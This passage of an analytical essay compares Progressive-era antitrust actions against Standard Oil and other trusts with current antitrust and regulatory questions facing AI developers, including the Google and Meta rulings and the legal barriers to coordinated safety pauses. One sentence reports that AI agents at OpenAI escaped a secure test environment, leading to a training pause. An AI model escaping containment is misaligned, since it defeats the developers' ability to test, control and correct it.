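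| 9 | Doctors expect McKinley to recover | +3.3% | +1.97 points |
| 13 | McKinley close to death | −5.1% | −1.41 points |
| 16 | Roosevelt promises to continue McKinley's policies | +4.9% | +1.97 points |

Investors already knew about the shooting by 13 September, and the main news that day was that Roosevelt would probably become president, so the initial fall more likely reflected fear of Roosevelt than fear of anarchists. Share prices fell by only 1.6 percent on average after six other shootings of presidents. Baker and colleagues also found that companies whose planned mergers had fallen through did better than others on the days of bad news, presumably because they stood to gain if the government restrained their larger rivals. The comparison of merged companies with others covers only 48 companies and excludes Standard Oil, whose shares were not on the exchange.

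These figures measure investors' expectations rather than results. A share price reflects the earnings investors expect, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is, and they can be wrong. They were wrong on 16 September, when prices rose because Roosevelt promised to leave McKinley's policies "absolutely unbroken". Five months later his attorney general announced the suit against Northern Securities, and merged companies then lost about 1.3 percent of their value relative to other companies by 1 March.

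Baker and colleagues examined the accounts of railroads from 1895 to 1905. After 1901, the return on assets of railroads that had recently merged fell by half a percentage point compared with other railroads. This was a substantial loss, equal to about a tenth of the average return in 1901, and it suggests that Roosevelt's policy cost these companies money. But the comparison cannot show whether freight became cheaper or whether the country as a whole was better off. Most other industries did not publish good enough accounts for a similar test.

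### The case that the suits did little

The doubters' best evidence is the growth of Rockefeller's fortune. According to the Cato Institute, he was worth about $300 million when the Supreme Court ordered the break-up in May 1911 and more than $900 million by the end of 1913. Roosevelt joked that Wall Street must now be praying for "another dissolution". If the break-up had forced the Standard companies to compete, their combined profits and their share prices should have fallen, other things being equal.

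Cars were creating a huge new market for petrol, which might also explain the rise in Standard Oil's share price. Michael Reksulak and co-authors (2004) considered this and several other explanations but found no support for any of them. The others were that investors expected the break-up to fail, that they had undervalued the shares earlier because Standard published so little about itself, and that they were relieved the case was over. The Cato Institute relies on this study but goes further than it does, treating the rise as evidence that the remedy failed.

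The break-up may even have made the companies more valuable by freeing their managers. William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil of Indiana, had developed thermal cracking, a process that more than doubled the petrol a refinery could get from a barrel of crude. The New York headquarters thought it "foolhardy" to use the process on a large scale, and Burton got permission only after the Indiana company became independent. The other Standard companies later copied the process, and competitors could license it. This is only one example, and the financial records are too thin to show how much the process added to Rockefeller's wealth. Still, it fits Acemoglu and Johnson's hope that a break-up would let more people decide what to try.

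Studies of other cases have also found small effects. Baker and colleagues list several that found modest or negligible changes in share prices, including Malcolm Burns's 1977 study of the forced dissolution of trusts. They think such studies may understate the effect, because investors had usually expected the decisions. Standard's case had run for more than four years before the judgment. Baker and colleagues also cite a 1995 study of the government's unsuccessful suit against U.S. Steel, which found that the suit raised the share prices of the company's customers, who presumably expected cheaper steel.

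Doubters also point to Standard's shrinking share of refining before 1911. The Cato Institute adds that Congress repealed a protective tariff in 1909, which let Royal Dutch Shell into the American market. But antitrust law also contributed to the decline, through the Texas action that helped keep Standard off the Gulf Coast. Standard faced many other legal actions, and the historian Bruce Bringhurst (1979), according to the Cato Institute, counted 33 complaints against it between 1880 and 1911. The complaints did not break Standard's power, since it remained the largest refiner throughout, but an account limited to the 1911 decree leaves out most of the legal pressure on the company.

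A more serious charge is that the Sherman Act made companies larger, as the economist George Bittlingmayer argued in 1985. Langlois accepts a version of this argument, as do Baker and colleagues. The courts of the 1890s banned price agreements between competitors but seemed to allow mergers, so companies that could no longer run a cartel had a reason to merge. The meatpackers responded similarly after the government won an injunction against their cartel in 1902. The three largest planned a merger, and when that fell through, they set up the jointly owned National Packing Company, which helped them keep prices stable.

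The timing fits Bittlingmayer's argument, but Baker and colleagues name the law as only one of several causes of the merger wave, so it is hard to say how many of the mergers would have happened anyway. The argument is also mainly a criticism of banning cartels without challenging mergers. A government that did both would not have created the same incentive to merge, and the Northern Securities judgment of 1904 went some way towards closing that gap in enforcement.

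### Restraining how companies behaved

Lamoreaux takes a position between the reforms' admirers and doubters. She thinks the Progressives' main achievement was policing how large companies treated competitors while still letting companies grow by innovating. After 1914, nobody could build a monopoly as Rockefeller had, by buying nearly all of his rivals.

Lamoreaux's main example is the meatpackers, who had grown large through a real innovation, the refrigerated railroad car. In 1910 the government brought criminal charges against the directors of National Packing, and in 1912 a jury acquitted them. The next day, the owners announced that they would dissolve the company. Lamoreaux argues that years of prosecution had taught them how risky it was to cooperate with competitors. In a 2024 interview, *Are Past Anti-Trust Approaches Appropriate Today?*, she said that companies have repeatedly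 become more careful when the authorities were active, so even "saber-rattling" is useful.

The meatpackers behaved differently after the reforms, but they did not become smaller. The five largest sold 75 percent of the dressed beef in interstate trade in 1907–08 and 81 percent in 1916–17. They also bought control of livestock markets and kept it until a 1920 settlement with the government required them to sell. Across American business as a whole, Lamoreaux finds no clear trend in concentration over the following decades. The largest companies also became more secure. About two-thirds of the 100 largest companies of 1903 had closed or shrunk within two decades, while more than 90 percent of the 100 largest of 1919 kept at least the real value of their assets for half a century.

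The reforms did little to reduce the size of corporations. They probably did reduce corporations' freedom to crush competitors, although much of the evidence comes from particular industries. The effect on political influence is harder to judge. Standard Oil gave $250,000 to the campaign against the Democrat William Jennings Bryan in 1896, and by the end of 1908 Congress and nineteen states had restricted corporate money in elections. Lamoreaux calls the federal ban a first step, but she does not measure how much influence companies lost.

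Many historians are less impressed than Lamoreaux by a system that left giant companies in place. Lipartito (2013), in *The Antimonopoly Tradition*, describes their view that the older antimonopoly movement was essentially over after 1911, because the rule of reason allowed big business and was meant only to curb its abuses. He disagrees and argues that distrust of monopoly also pushed companies to accept some responsibility to society.

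Enforcement was uneven too. Courts dismissed most of the Federal Trade Commission's early complaints, and by the late 1920s business interests had essentially captured the agency. Kolko would have predicted roughly that capture, but it came more than a decade after the law, and the agency recovered in the 1930s.

U.S. Steel is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that policing companies' conduct doesn't affect innovation. It avoided a break-up by letting its market share fall below half and setting prices high enough to keep its competitors profitable. Langlois writes that it also chose not to innovate because it feared prosecution. Lamoreaux largely agrees about the result. In her slides for *The Issue of Bigness in Antitrust Enforcement*, she notes that a few companies continued to dominate steel until the 1970s and that their lack of innovation had "disastrous consequences for American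 industry".

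## Whether the lesson carries over to AI firms

### Where the concentration is

Standard Oil dominated one industry, whereas several companies compete to build the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sell rival chatbots by subscription, and Chinese developers compete with all four. Their suppliers face much less competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips and the Dutch company ASML has an almost total monopoly on the lithography machines needed to make them. Both are foreign, so an American court would struggle to break up either.

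The number of developers could also shrink. In *Exploring Antitrust and Platform Power in Generative AI*, Kollnig and Li (2023) argued that new entrants would struggle to pay for the data, engineers and computing that a leading model requires, while the big technology companies could draw on their profits from search and advertising. They singled out Google, which has its own chips, cloud and models. Anthropic's rise since then is only partial evidence against this prediction, because the company raised some of its money from Google and Amazon and rents computers from both.

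An AI firm has no obvious line along which to break it up. The Standard companies of 1911 had their own refineries and managers, so the Supreme Court could separate them by ordering the holding company to distribute their shares. OpenAI and Anthropic are each built around one family of models. A court could divide the staff and the computers, but both halves would need the same model. Each would presumably leave with a copy, which would add one more competitor to a race that already has several.

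A court could more easily separate the layers of the business. Google might have to give up its cloud business, or the Android phones and Chrome browser that let it put its AI in front of users. This would help independent developers who now depend on a competitor for computing or customers. However, Kollnig and Li point out that American antitrust thinking since the 1970s has mostly tolerated companies that own several layers, on the theory that they still face competitors in each one. Neo-Brandeisians such as Lina Khan and Tim Wu reject that theory. Acemoglu and Johnson would welcome a break-up but do not expect it to change what the companies build.

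### The Google and Meta rulings

The closest modern equivalent to Standard's railroad rebates is probably Google's payments to Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others to make its search engine the default on their devices. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had used these exclusive deals to maintain an illegal monopoly. The government asked him to make Google sell Chrome and to ban the payments.

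In September 2025 Mehta refused both requests. He ended the exclusive agreements and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, and his final judgment that December set a six-year term for the remedies, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). He thought chatbots such as ChatGPT might prove "game changers", though they were not yet close to replacing Google. He also wanted to keep Google's dominance in search from spreading to AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*.

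In 1911, the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil even though competitors had been taking market share from it for years. Judge Mehta found that no rival had taken market share from Google, but he declined to break it up because it might face competition in the future.

Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, thinks Mehta was right not to order a break-up and fitted the remedy well to the offence. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, thinks Mehta left Google with the means to break the law again. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs on the government's side. He makes the same complaint about Judge Leonie Brinkema, who found that Google had forced website publishers to use its advertising software but declined in September 2026 to make it sell that business.

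The search case is now on appeal. Enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

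The case against Meta failed at an earlier stage, on whether the company had a monopoly. The Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2020, arguing that Facebook had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid competing with them. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Meta Victory in FTC Case*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that the commission had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, regardless of its power when it bought the two companies in 2012 and 2014.

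AI mattered here too, because it picks the videos each user sees. Posts from friends now take up only 17 percent of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spend on Instagram. Boasberg found that AI-recommended short videos from strangers had mostly replaced those posts (the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025)). He therefore counted TikTok and YouTube as direct competitors, which made Meta's market share too small for a monopoly. The commission appealed in January 2026.

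American agencies have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, though trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The government did prove twice that Google broke the law, and it won court orders governing the company's behaviour. This record fits Lamoreaux's preference for policing conduct much better than it fits the hope of another breakup like Standard Oil's in 1911. A case against an AI developer would probably be even harder, because the government would have to define a market that changes faster than social media.

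### How long antitrust takes

The Standard Oil judgment came twenty-one years after the Sherman Act, but a new case would need less time, since courts spent much of that period working out what the act meant. The suit against Standard Oil took four and a half years, and the one against Northern Securities took about two.

Modern antitrust cases are no quicker than those of the Progressive Era. The government sued Google over search in October 2020, and six years later the appeals are unfinished. The Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta took almost five years to reach a judgment, and by then the market had changed so much that the commission's definition of it no longer held.

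AI is changing faster than either market did. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the research institute METR has found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles about every four months. If that pace continued through a case as long as Standard's, the length would double 13 times, growing more than 8,000-fold. It may well not continue, but even at a much slower pace, the court would end up ruling on products that nobody used any more. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei complained of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus", a description that fits the courts at least as well as Congress.

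Even a slow or unsuccessful antitrust case can change companies' behaviour, as the meatpackers showed. Antitrust may influence AI companies in the same way, although some of the behaviour it discourages could be useful.

### When competition is the danger

Standard Oil's critics mainly objected to how it eliminated competition. Many AI researchers have nearly the opposite worry about safety, that companies cut corners because they have competitors. Each developer might prefer that everyone slow down, but a developer that slows down alone loses its place to a less careful one. In a 2023 letter, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. By July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework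 that could slow development (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

If this worry is right, splitting a developer in two could make matters worse. The opposing argument is that competition rewards safety, since customers can leave a company whose products do harm, and that a single dominant developer would answer to nobody. Competition probably has both effects. Customers may leave a company whose chatbot gives them bad advice, but they have less reason to leave over a risk that falls mostly on other people.

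The Progressives relied on regulation rather than competition to make products safe. The food and meat laws of 1906 set rules for every company in the trade, so no packer had to trust its rivals to be careful. These laws seem to be a better precedent for AI safety than the break-up of the trusts.

Without such a law, developers would have to agree among themselves, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act may forbid that. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, but they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever their justification. These include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause looks a lot like such an agreement.

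Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a sufficient defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Felstead's 2025 paper compares four versions of a pause in which developers stop work when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. All four come from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett.

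| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to test models, warn one another and stop | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with one auditor, who tells all of them to stop when a model fails | Somewhat lower, but one company's failure still halts the others |
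| Legal requirement | A law orders developers to stop | None |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and compliance checks, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs argue that customers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than they would under competition. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own,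 or to companies asking the government for rules.

The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. Public statements on the same day suggest one, but Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat unspoken coordination as a violation of Section 1. Still, companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused, so a company's lawyers would have to take the risk seriously whatever the odds of losing.

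Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Both may be right, but about different kinds of cooperation. A binding agreement to pause carries much more legal risk than joint safety testing or accident reports, which Felstead thinks are unlikely to cause serious trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic have already done such testing, on each other's public models in 2025.

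In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of antitrust experts whether an agreed slowdown should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought agencies lack both the authority and the expertise to weigh safety against competition, but still preferred guidance to an exemption because officials can withdraw outdated guidance.

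The Justice Department can already tell a company in advance how it would view a planned agreement, and the antitrust agencies are rewriting their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026)). A 1993 law also protects joint research by requiring courts to use the rule of reason and letting the partners limit damages to the actual loss. That law excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to specific dangers.

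A serious weakness of guidance is that it does not bind private plaintiffs. The subscribers could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved every word of Amodei's essay. An act of Congress would solve this but looks unlikely soon. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). By September Josh Hawley, who has praised Theodore Roosevelt's fight with the trusts, was saying that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

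### Public opinion and political money

The muckraking magazines had no broadcasters to compete with, whereas an investigation like *The New Yorker*'s article on Altman competes with everything else people read and watch. Tarbell could also draw on decades of official investigations, but much of what the public knows about dangerous behaviour by AI systems comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026, for example, Fortune reported OpenAI's own statement that its AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. The antitrust trials have started to produce an independent record, including the estimate of what Google pays Apple, but that record concerns search more than AI.

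The public seems to need little persuading. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. The poll does not show how many people would change their vote over it. The farmers who pressed for the first railroad and antitrust laws had their own organisations, and members of Congress depended on their support. Nobody has yet built anything comparable for restraining AI firms.

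States have moved first, as Ohio and Texas did against Standard Oil. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws resemble the Bureau of Corporations more than the Sherman Act, because they mostly require disclosure. Disclosure can be a useful start, since the bureau's reports led to stronger laws within a few years.

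The industry can spend money against such laws much more freely than the trusts could after 1907. The Tillman Act, passed that year, banned corporate contributions to federal candidates, and the ban is still in force. But since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, companies can spend as much as they like on political advertising if they do not coordinate it with a candidate. In August 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that technology investors and executives were putting more than $100 million into a network of political groups, called Leading the Future, to oppose strict AI rules. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Standard Oil gave $250,000 to the campaign against Bryan in 1896, which would be something like $10 million today.

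This is a particular problem for Acemoglu and Johnson's version of the precedent, since they rate the ban on corporate contributions above the antitrust laws. But not all AI money goes to the same side. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

### Companies that ask for regulation

Kolko argued that big business wanted Progressive regulation because it held back smaller competitors, and some people now suspect AI companies of the same motive. In June 2026 Amodei said the government should have the power to block dangerous AI systems (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). The investor David Sacks mocked the proposal as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Kollnig and Li made a more careful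 version of the argument in 2023, warning that strict duties in the European Union's draft AI law could favour companies with the money to comply.

The American state laws do not fit that pattern well. New York's safety duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they fall on the leading firms rather than on start-ups. Much of the industry has also opposed regulation, which would be odd if regulation mainly protected it. In October 2026 the Chamber of Commerce objected to a set of AI bills in New York City and asked whether they were necessary now that the state had the RAISE Act (Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). Business groups may use a mild law to resist a stricter one, which is closer to Kolko's claim that companies wanted to head off radical demands.

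The request for an antitrust exemption is more suspicious, because the exemption would remove a restraint on the companies that asked for it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and argue that safety talks can go ahead without an exemption. The Trump administration described it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies were sincere in seeking both more regulation and protection from antitrust law (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

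Those two requests can be consistent, since a company that fears a race might want either a law that slows everyone or permission to agree on a slowdown. The terms of an exemption would be better evidence of motive than the request. Permission to agree on release dates could do a great deal to protect the leading companies from competition, while sharing test results would do little.
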